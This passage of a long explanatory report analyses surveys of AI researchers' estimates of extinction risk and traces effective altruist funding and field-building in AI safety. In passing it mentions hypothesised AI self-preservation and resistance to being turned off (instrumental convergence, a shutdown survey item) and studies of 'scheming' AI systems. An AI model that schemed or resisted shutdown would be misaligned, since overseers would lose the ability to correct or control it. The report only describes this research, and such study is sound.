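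In 2016 the group wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of those who had published at either conference the year before. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and emailed 20,066 people who had published in any of the six the year before. About 1,600 of the emails bounced, and 2,778 people answered.

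For the main question about outcomes, respondents supposed that there will one day be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
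| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad result | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Gave an extremely bad result at least 10% | Not given | 48% | 38% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median doesn't show how widely the answers varied. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad result at least a 5% chance, and one in ten gave it at least 25%. About 68% thought good results more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extinction or something comparable at least a 5% chance. Most of the pessimists gave an extremely good result at least a 5% chance.

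The last two rounds came before and after the events that changed Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's minds. The 2022 survey closed in August, about four months before ChatGPT came out. The 2023 survey opened in October, after GPT-4, Hinton's resignation and the statement on extinction. Researchers in the second survey expected high-level machine intelligence 13 years sooner than those in the first, but they did not rate the danger higher. The median estimate stayed at 5%, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and fewer people gave 10% or more.

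Hinton and Bengio were therefore unusual. The field as a whole was also surprised by AI's progress, but it did not become more pessimistic about the outcome. Researchers' estimates of the risk also didn't rise after a year of publicity about extinction, which counts against the view that they were repeating what they had read in the news. The comparison has two weaknesses. The 2023 sample was broader, although researchers who had published at the original two conferences answered much like everyone else. The question was also about the long run, so a researcher who thought the eventual risk was 5% had no reason to change that estimate just because advanced AI might arrive sooner.

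### How much the wording matters

Everyone answered the question about five outcomes and also received one of three questions that asked about extinction directly. The first version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives the exact wordings. All three questions asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the table shows how they differed.

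| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run result is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

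Between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities.

The last row should not be the highest. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Someone could also use an obedient system to make a plague, for example. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet the people who got the narrower question gave higher answers on average. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so luck in who got which question probably doesn't explain the gap. The narrower question probably drew higher answers because it described how the disaster could happen, and people tend to find an event more likely once they can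 picture it.

The forecasts of when machines will overtake people contain a much larger discrepancy. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Some forecasts also look wrong in hindsight. In 2023 respondents thought it would take 22 years before AI had an even chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals, but by June 2026 Hinton was marvelling at a new proof by an AI.

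Ordinary people's answers can vary even more. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when they were first shown the odds of some very unlikely events. People who seldom think about small probabilities may say "5%" when they mean only that something is unlikely. AI researchers are more used to numbers and should be less easily swayed, but nobody tried the same experiment on them. Their 5% is best read as a rough way of saying "probably not, but I can't rule it out" rather than as a measurement of the risk.

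### Who paid, and who answered

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives away much of his money, paid for the surveys described in the 2025 paper. The acknowledgements thank William MacAskill, Nick Beckstead, Dan Hendrycks and Tallinn, among many others. An organisation close to effective altruism (EA) therefore produced the most quoted figure for what AI researchers believe, using the movement's money.

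In January 2024, a *Scientific American* article headlined "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks" reported that some AI researchers thought the survey's results were biased towards alarm, citing its funding and the way its questions were framed.

Donors could have affected the result through who was surveyed, what they were asked or how the answers were reported. The reporting is the easiest to check, because the group registered its 2023 analysis in advance and put its anonymised data online. The questions are also public. They steered people towards extreme outcomes, since even someone who had never thought about extinction had to put a number on it, but they did not suggest a high number, and respondents could write zero.

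The choice of people is harder to settle. With a response rate of 15%, the result could be badly wrong if worried researchers were keener to take part. Grace and her colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and by offering $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. (The emails did name some of the organisers and link to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have found out more.) They also compared 369 people who answered with 589 who did not:

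- Researchers in industry were 61% as common among those who answered.
- Women were 66% as common.
- People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely.

Most of these characteristics made little difference to respondents' views of the outcome. Academics and industry researchers had the same median, and 59% of those with over 1,000 citations gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad result, compared with 58% of all respondents. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so it is unlikely that the sample was full of activists. Some well-known signatories of the 2023 statement did take part, including Bengio, Hendrycks and Bart Selman, but a few people can't move the median of 2,778 respondents.

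These checks make a large bias less likely but don't rule it out. Two professors in the same country with the same number of citations can hold opposite opinions about extinction, and the worried one may be more willing to spend 16 minutes on the survey.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of what self-selection might do. The organisers of the event, held at Harvard, asked their audience almost the same question. Before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' median of 5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, but they also answered more than two years later, after a great deal of progress in AI, and the wording and answer format were slightly different. Any self-selection among the researchers would have to be far weaker than this, given their much lower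 median.

Other surveys of researchers have produced similar or somewhat lower figures. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning authors the question about five outcomes, and the median probability for an extremely bad result was 2%. In 2022, 36% of the 327 language-processing researchers surveyed by another group agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That question includes disasters that most people would survive, and "plausibly" could mean almost any probability, so the 36% can't be converted into a figure for extinction.

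In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the direct questions about extinction, while those who took theirs in North America or Europe gave 5%. If EA had persuaded the field to worry, we would expect the highest numbers from Western universities, where most EA groups are. This evidence against EA's influence is only suggestive, because many researchers with Asian degrees now work in the West, and the median was the same for all regions on the question about five outcomes.

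### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) objected to AI Impacts asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They argued that this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and leaves them no room to say that something else matters more. They preferred to let researchers name their own concerns.

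The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey ran for a month in the summer of 2024, and respondents were not paid. The team gives a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses it analysed were 4.3% of the number invited. The sample was broader than that of AI Impacts because it included scientists in other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it.

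One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories. The table lists the five most common categories, followed by the four closest to existential risk.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
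| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

About 126 people gave an answer that the team classed as existential risk. Nearly as many either said that nothing worried them (1.4%) or did not address the question (1.5%). The team concluded that only 3% of researchers prioritize existential risk and that most view AI as a "normal" technology.

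The 3% is a little too low as a measure of concern about losing control of AI. Some people wrote that AI might not share human values, or that people would gradually lose their power to machines. These are much the same worry, but the team put them in other categories. Adding the last four rows gives 10.4%, which is an upper limit because one answer could go into as many as three categories. The shares in the full list add up to about 137%, so there was a good deal of overlap. If every answer in the three smaller categories was also in the largest, the total would be only 4.0%, so the true figure is somewhere between 4.0% and 10.4%.

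Even 10.4% may be too high, since one of the answers under "advanced AI" reads, "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which doesn't sound like fear. But a separate category for unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) includes a person who wrote that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready".

The team did combine categories for misuse, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Comparing that total with 3% for a single category exaggerates the difference. A fairer comparison is nearly 25% against at most 10.4%, which still puts misuse well ahead.

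The answers also varied with what people expected of the technology. About half the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The latter group was more likely to name hype (10% against 2%). This fits Bengio's change of mind, which came when he decided that AGI might be close.

### How both results can be true

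A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will ever cause extinction, and a 95% chance that criminals and propagandists will do serious harm with it in the next five years. She would answer 5% if AI Impacts asked her for the probability of extinction, and misuse if UCL asked what worried her most, because misuse is nearly certain to do serious harm and has already begun. These answers are consistent. If every researcher shared her opinions, the median estimate for extinction would be 5%, and nobody would name it as their main worry.

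She might answer UCL differently if she ranked her worries by expected deaths, as many effective altruists do. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people comes to 400 million expected deaths, more than fraud and propaganda are likely to cause. Most people focus more on harms that are likely, close and possible to do something about.

The AI Impacts survey itself contains evidence that researchers were doing this. In another part, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of 11 possible problems deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%, then authoritarian rulers controlling their populations and dangerous groups making weapons such as engineered viruses, both at 73%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked lower. So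 a group whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% or 10% also put misinformation first, much as the UCL respondents put misuse and misinformation near the top.

But each survey helps to prevent a misreading of the other. UCL's recorded only each person's greatest worry, so researchers who didn't name extinction may still think it possible. The AI Impacts result doesn't show that researchers live in fear. Few people would board an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing, yet these researchers go on building AI, and many want faster progress. In 2023, 38% said that faster progress over the next five years would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, 35% preferred slower progress, and 27% chose the current speed. More than half (55%) thought that other people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

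Perhaps some of the respondents who wrote 5% did not believe it as they would a mechanic's warning about the plane. Others may have thought the danger was decades away, or that they couldn't reduce it by quitting. The surveys don't show which explanations are right, because they recorded respondents' estimates but not what respondents had done about the risk.

### Do researchers know the arguments?

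If most researchers don't worry much, they may have considered the case for danger and rejected it, or they may never have come across it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out which. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents worked in universities and 16% in industry. Another 9%, or about ten people, were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that funded his study.

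His headline result is that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. "Catastrophic" covers far more than extinction, and one can agree that researchers should be concerned about a danger without expecting it to happen. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have thought both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated.

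Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the name for Steve Omohundro's point that a machine with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and acquire resources. His detailed results show that 21% knew the term well or fairly well, though his summary gives that figure as the share who had heard of it. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. By comparison, 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

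Many researchers seem to accept the idea that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control (51% agreed), without knowing what safety researchers call it. AI Impacts found something similar when it asked about Stuart Russell's warning that a machine may follow its instructions to the letter and miss what people wanted. It found that 54% of respondents considered this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, although respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

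People who knew the terms were more worried. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

But the causation could also go the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. The safety researchers in the sample know the vocabulary because they chose a career in the subject, and even a few of them can create a correlation in a group of 111. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which means differences in one account for about 5% of the variation in the other.

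Field also ran an experiment to test whether reading about AI risk makes people more concerned. He randomly assigned each person one of four short texts: Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's essay from *Wired*, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. People were slightly more concerned afterwards, but the changes were too small to rule out chance, and the frightening texts raised concern no more than the news article did. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The result is still weak evidence against the idea that showing researchers the argument would be enough to alarm them.

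AI Impacts also found that people who had thought more about the subject were more worried. On the direct questions about extinction, the median answer was 9% among those who had thought a lot and 5% among those who had thought little. The 2025 paper also reports a much larger gap, which is probably a mistake. According to the paper, 71% of those who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad result above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. That would mean about 1,000 people in those two groups answered above 10%. Only about 1,030 people in the whole survey answered 10% or more, so almost none of the roughly 970 other respondents could have done so. The paper also gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%.

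David Krueger was alarmed before he asked his colleagues about the argument, Bengio knew it for years before it alarmed him, and Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun know it and still reject it. Reading is clearly not enough to cause this worry, though it may be necessary, since few people would think of Omohundro's argument themselves.

### Newer surveys, and the opinions of safety leaders

The AI Impacts answers are now three years old and UCL's are more than two, and more recent surveys have mostly asked about other things. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise two from 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose panel had been sceptical in 2009, surveyed 475 people in the field. It found that 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% thought it more important to design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than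 to pursue AGI directly. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found them more optimistic about the technology than the public, but just as keen on more regulation. Neither result is an estimate of extinction risk, but they show that caution is common among people who like the technology and, in the AAAI survey, among people who doubted that AGI was near.

A larger study that year by Luye Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw the technology's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, thought both were high, compared with 21% of the public. Some AI Impacts respondents likewise thought both wonderful and terrible results were possible.

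Support for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023, when only 35% of the researchers surveyed preferred slower progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys used different questions, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how much opinion has changed. Researchers might want to slow down because of cyberattacks or lost jobs rather than extinction.

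People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates than machine-learning researchers in general. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, organised by the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, so their estimates would be somewhat higher than for AI alone. The organisers had also invited people who worked on these dangers, and they published only the answers that people agreed to share.

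The table shows these medians alongside some from a 2022 forecasting tournament run by Karger and others, which Grace and colleagues cite. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| Group | Year | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
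| Existential-risk experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| 655 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% |
| 59 safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

The tournament took place before ChatGPT, and participants estimated only the chance of extinction, which is lower than the chance of extinction or disempowerment. Some of the safety leaders also distinguished extinction from disempowerment in their comments. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humanity would permanently lose power.

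Even allowing for those differences, the safety leaders were considerably more pessimistic than the researchers. The lowest estimate from any of the 59 safety leaders was 5%, the same as the typical researcher's. If machine-learning researchers got their opinions from the EA network, they adopted only a weaker version of them. They thought the danger likely enough to want more safety research, but most of them worried more about other things.

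## What have effective altruist money and organisations built?

Effective altruist donors seem to have paid for most of the specialised work on AI catastrophe until about 2023. They built training programmes, research non-profits and a pool of policy staff. They also gained an early seat on OpenAI's board and were among Anthropic's early investors. The resulting field is small, close-knit and partly cut off from the rest of AI research. Most of the money is recent. The whole field spent about $9 million in 2017, while the movement's largest fund alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

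### From $9 million to $1 billion

The first three figures below come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a guide for people seeking grants. The last three are Coefficient Giving's own, from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million | All spending on AI safety |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Effective altruists' spending on AI safety |
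| 2022 | About $73 million | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants |
| 2024 | $168 million | The same fund's grants for technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | The same |

The rows measure slightly different things, but those differences are far too small to explain the growth. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants from 2015 to 2021, found that the annual total rose by an average of about $9 million a year, with big swings. Between 2024 and 2025 it rose by $183 million. In August 2026 alone the fund committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025.

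These are commitments, which grantees may spend over several years. For example, a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three years. The fund's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. The fund also works much faster than it used to. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who wants to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, it approved $10 million for him.

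Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for the hurry. It thinks AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, and it wants organisations to be ready for the money it expects from a wave of new donors. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, used to run its global health grants and at first doubted that the AI work was as important as his colleagues thought. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he wrote that people who expected AGI soon had predicted events much better than he had. So the AI progress that changed Yoshua Bengio's mind also helped persuade the movement to spend more.

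### What Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion includes

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research David Sacks relied on, counts more broadly. According to Fortune (2025), she put the total at over $1 billion in 2025 and identified donors including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Her October 2026 map totals $2.879 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient Giving.

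That share is about $2.04 billion. The fund's own figures add up to roughly $830 million by the end of 2025, with part of 2023 missing. Most of the difference must be money for 2026 or grants that the fund files under other headings. Weiss-Blatt includes projected sums, so not all of her total has been spent.

By about the middle of 2023, the fund had given some $307 million to AI safety, about 15% of the share on Weiss-Blatt's map. By then Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds and hundreds of researchers had signed the statement on extinction. Most of the $2.879 billion came too late to have influenced any of them, though it could certainly have influenced what voters and legislators heard afterwards.

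A tally of donors also leaves out what companies and governments spend on the same problem, and what opponents spend on fighting regulation.

### Has global health received more?

Effective altruists often reply that AI is only part of what they fund. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health and development has for many years received "much more money than AI".

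Robinson is right about the past. In 2019 the movement spent about $185 million on global health and $40 million on AI. But the gap has been closing fast. In 2025 GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, committed $418 million, not much more than the $351 million Coefficient Giving committed to AI. In July 2026 GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reported more than $400 million in the first half of the year and predicted a total that might approach or exceed $1 billion. Coefficient Giving alone expects to exceed $1 billion for AI, and other AI funders are growing too. Global health also has EA donors who don't give through GiveWell, so either cause could receive more in 2026, but Robinson's claim that global health gets "much more" now looks doubtful.

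Even where his reply is true, it answers only the critics' charge that the movement is a front for AI campaigners. The movement could still have a lot of influence over AI safety, because a modest part of EA's budget can be most of a small field's income. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that effective altruists are a small part of the global health world, which has governments and the Gates Foundation behind it, but that they dominate AI safety, partly because they were so early to give it priority.

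### Who else pays

In 2022 the four main funds linked to the movement gave about $117 million to AI safety. These were Open Philanthropy, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts money from all other sources at about $45 million in 2023. If the figures for the two years can be combined, EA-linked funds provided roughly 70% of the field's funding.

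Most of the $45 million was four companies' spending on their own safety teams. The estimate of that spending starts from guesses about the number of safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a start-up called Conjecture, multiplies by typical salaries, and doubles the result to cover offices, computers and other costs. That gives about $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It may be too low, because companies can spend far more on computing power than non-profits do.

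The figure for universities depends almost entirely on what counts as AI safety. Counting only academics in the EA network gives $220,000 a year, while a broad definition gives $64 million. Academics do a lot of research on making AI systems reliable and understandable, and counting all of it could put universities' contribution about level with EA's. The 70% figure therefore applies only to work that people did with advanced AI in mind.

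Some large gifts came from outside the main funds. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015, more than the whole field spent in 2017. In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that it valued at about $665 million, over twice what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety by mid-2023. No EA fund decided where Buterin's money went, though he has supported many of the movement's causes and could be considered part of it.

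Governments began funding this work later, with larger sums. Britain put £100 million in 2023 into an AI taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute, and Canada and Germany have promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars to Bengio's LawZero.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, shows how philanthropy is changing. It relies partly on guesses and lists some money twice because one fund gives to another.

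| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Five smaller funds | About $19 million | At least $30 million |

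Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the total in 2025 and is expected to supply about 56% in 2026, as EA donors lose their near-monopoly. The bulletin lists $400 million from Coefficient Giving, more than the organisation's own figure, because it counts grants from two of the organisation's funds. The largest new donor is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that is hardly neutral because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its definition of "AI resilience" includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

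### From a careers website to a job

Field-building means deliberately creating a research field through grants, courses, fellowships, career advice and events. When Open Philanthropy started, few people were qualified to take its money, so it paid to produce them. A newcomer might now go through these stages:

1. She reads advice from 80,000 Hours, which presents AI risk as a problem worth a career and runs a list of jobs. Or she joins a student group that reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
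2. She takes an introductory course from an organisation such as BlueDot Impact and learns the main arguments.
3. She wins a place on a fellowship, where an established researcher supervises her first project. The best known is the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS).
4. She gets a small grant to continue alone. The typical grant from the Long-Term Future Fund was $23,000.
5. She is hired by a non-profit, an AI company or a government institute, and a few years later she may supervise fellows or judge applications herself.

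The fifth stage makes the system grow, because people who finish the course become teachers and employers. Not everyone goes through all five stages, and the same donors may support each stage.

MATS began as a side project of some Stanford students. Its first grant from Open Philanthropy, in 2019, was $250,000, and its first class had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By March 2026 it was running several classes a year, each with around 100 people, and had a few dozen employees, according to Coefficient Giving. It accepted 4% to 7% of applicants and reported that over 80% of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security.

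That impressive figure doesn't show what MATS changed, because a programme that rejects at least 93% of applicants can choose people who were already determined to enter the field and good enough to get in without its help. Data on what happened to the applicants it narrowly rejected would be more informative.

Open Philanthropy gave nearly $7.5 million to doctoral students in the 2019 to 2022 classes of its AI fellowship, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, and gave many people and projects their first funding.

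Effective altruist money and organisations produced a small AI safety profession. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's size, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full-time, up from about 400 in 2022. Nearly half of the 1,100 worked on policy and other non-technical matters. By comparison, Katja Grace and her colleagues emailed 20,066 authors for a single survey. The movement had far too few recruits to change opinion in the machine-learning community by numbers alone. It had more effect on who works on AI safety full-time.

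### A community that produces its own evidence

In a 2024 study in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about existential risk had merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community". By this they meant a group with shared values and its own ways of deciding what is true. They drew on research into how scientific communities work and examined four of this one's activities:

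- **Forums and career advice.** People meet online, absorb the community's arguments and learn which jobs it values.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when advanced AI will arrive, and a near date makes the work seem urgent.
- **Research.** Members turn their worries into technical problems and often publish the results on their own forums.
- **Prize competitions.** Donors offer money for work on questions they have chosen, which can attract outsiders.

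Ahmed and colleagues' main criticism is that these activities reinforce one another. A forecast of early AGI justifies more grants, the grants pay for research on dangerous AI, and the research makes the forecast seem more alarming. Moral convictions and factual claims become hard to separate. As members take jobs in companies, universities and government, they bring conclusions that few outsiders have checked.

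The description fits the career path above well. But the study is an interpretation of how one community works, and by design it does not examine others in depth, including the AI ethics researchers who often criticise this one. Climate scientists and economists also train their successors, give each other prizes and sit on each other's grant committees, so showing that AI safety is unusually closed would require comparing it with other fields.

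The computer scientists Roytburg and Miller made one such comparison in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. AI ethics researchers concentrate on harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions about loans or policing. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and early 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, then recorded who had written papers with whom.

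Of the collaborations, 83.1% were between two safety specialists or two ethics specialists. If they had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about half. The few links between the two groups were also fragile, since 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of them.

The gap between safety and ethics researchers is real but narrower than the 83.1% figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of authors with at least two papers as mixed, because their work contained terms from both fields. The study's separate percentages for safety and ethics (73.5% and 68.2%) combine to give exactly 83.1% only if the calculation excludes these mixed authors. The figure therefore seems to leave out the half of the researchers most likely to connect the two fields.

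It is also a poor measure of EA's influence. People with no link to the movement must have written many of the safety papers, since the category includes ordinary work on reliability and security. The study also excluded preprints and forum posts, where the researchers closest to EA often publish, so it could have missed the most isolated people.

Roytburg and Miller trace the split to two complaints. People in AI ethics say that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already hurting, who are in effect told to wait for justice. Engineers object that demands for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into anything they can build or test. On the first complaint, whether EA donors took money from work on present harms depends on what they would otherwise have funded. If they would have funded work on biased algorithms, that work lost money, but a donor who cares mainly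 about extinction might have given to pandemic prevention instead.

### Is the field too insular?

Transformer is more critical, although Coefficient Giving is its main funder. It argues that safety researchers escaped the slowness of universities but also lost some of their checks. Many of these researchers live in Berkeley, San Francisco or London, and they work with, fund and sometimes marry one another. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and became head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards. His wife is a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR, which tests leading AI models for dangerous abilities, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife had joined the staff of MATS, one of his fund's grantees.

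Such ties make it harder to tell a grantee, an employer or a spouse that a line of research is a waste of money. They may still be innocent, and people in small professions often marry colleagues.

There is also some evidence of intellectual harm. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a neural network, reinvent existing methods because they don't follow the mainstream conferences. Dan Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm for that work "misguided" and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming" AI systems with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, when scientists who hoped for a breakthrough read too much into what the animals did. The group still took the danger from AI seriously and wanted stricter experiments.

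An older weakness, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, is that Bostrom's institute and Eliezer Yudkowsky's supplied many of the field's basic concepts, though only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research. Concepts from people who haven't built AI systems may not fit the systems engineers later build.

Safety researchers have replies. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he says is like three years elsewhere in the world. Machine-learning researchers of every opinion now post papers online before peer review. Conference reviewers are overworked, and some have ChatGPT do the reviewing. US government agencies showed little interest in funding alignment research, so researchers relied on donors who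 were interested. For years the mainstream of the field did not want them either. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, likened its attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

These replies explain why the field became insular, but they do less to show that insularity does no harm. David Krueger, himself a safety researcher, reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave three reasons for not publishing at the usual conferences: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Only the third reason has much to do with urgency. But the field is becoming less isolated. MATS applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and Saphra says safety has become very popular among computer science students.

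### The board seat at OpenAI

People worried about AI risk helped to start AI companies before effective altruism had money. Yudkowsky wanted the world to be careful about superintelligence, but he also helped DeepMind, the first company that set out to build AGI, get funding. Campos and Schiff recount that he introduced its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to Peter Thiel, his institute's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor.

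The movement itself tried to influence a company in 2017, when Open Philanthropy agreed to give OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and it later said it had received about $130 million in donations in total, so the grant made up nearly a quarter. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted a working relationship with OpenAI and a seat on its board, which Holden Karnofsky took.

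Effective altruists still argue about whether the grant to OpenAI was wise. Its defenders think that an early say in OpenAI's decisions was well worth the money. Its critics think that the grant made OpenAI respectable to people worried about AI, many of whom went to work there, and that these recruits did more than the money to help it advance faster. Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that faster progress is bad in itself because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force, and he guessed that another company in its place would have cared less about the risks.

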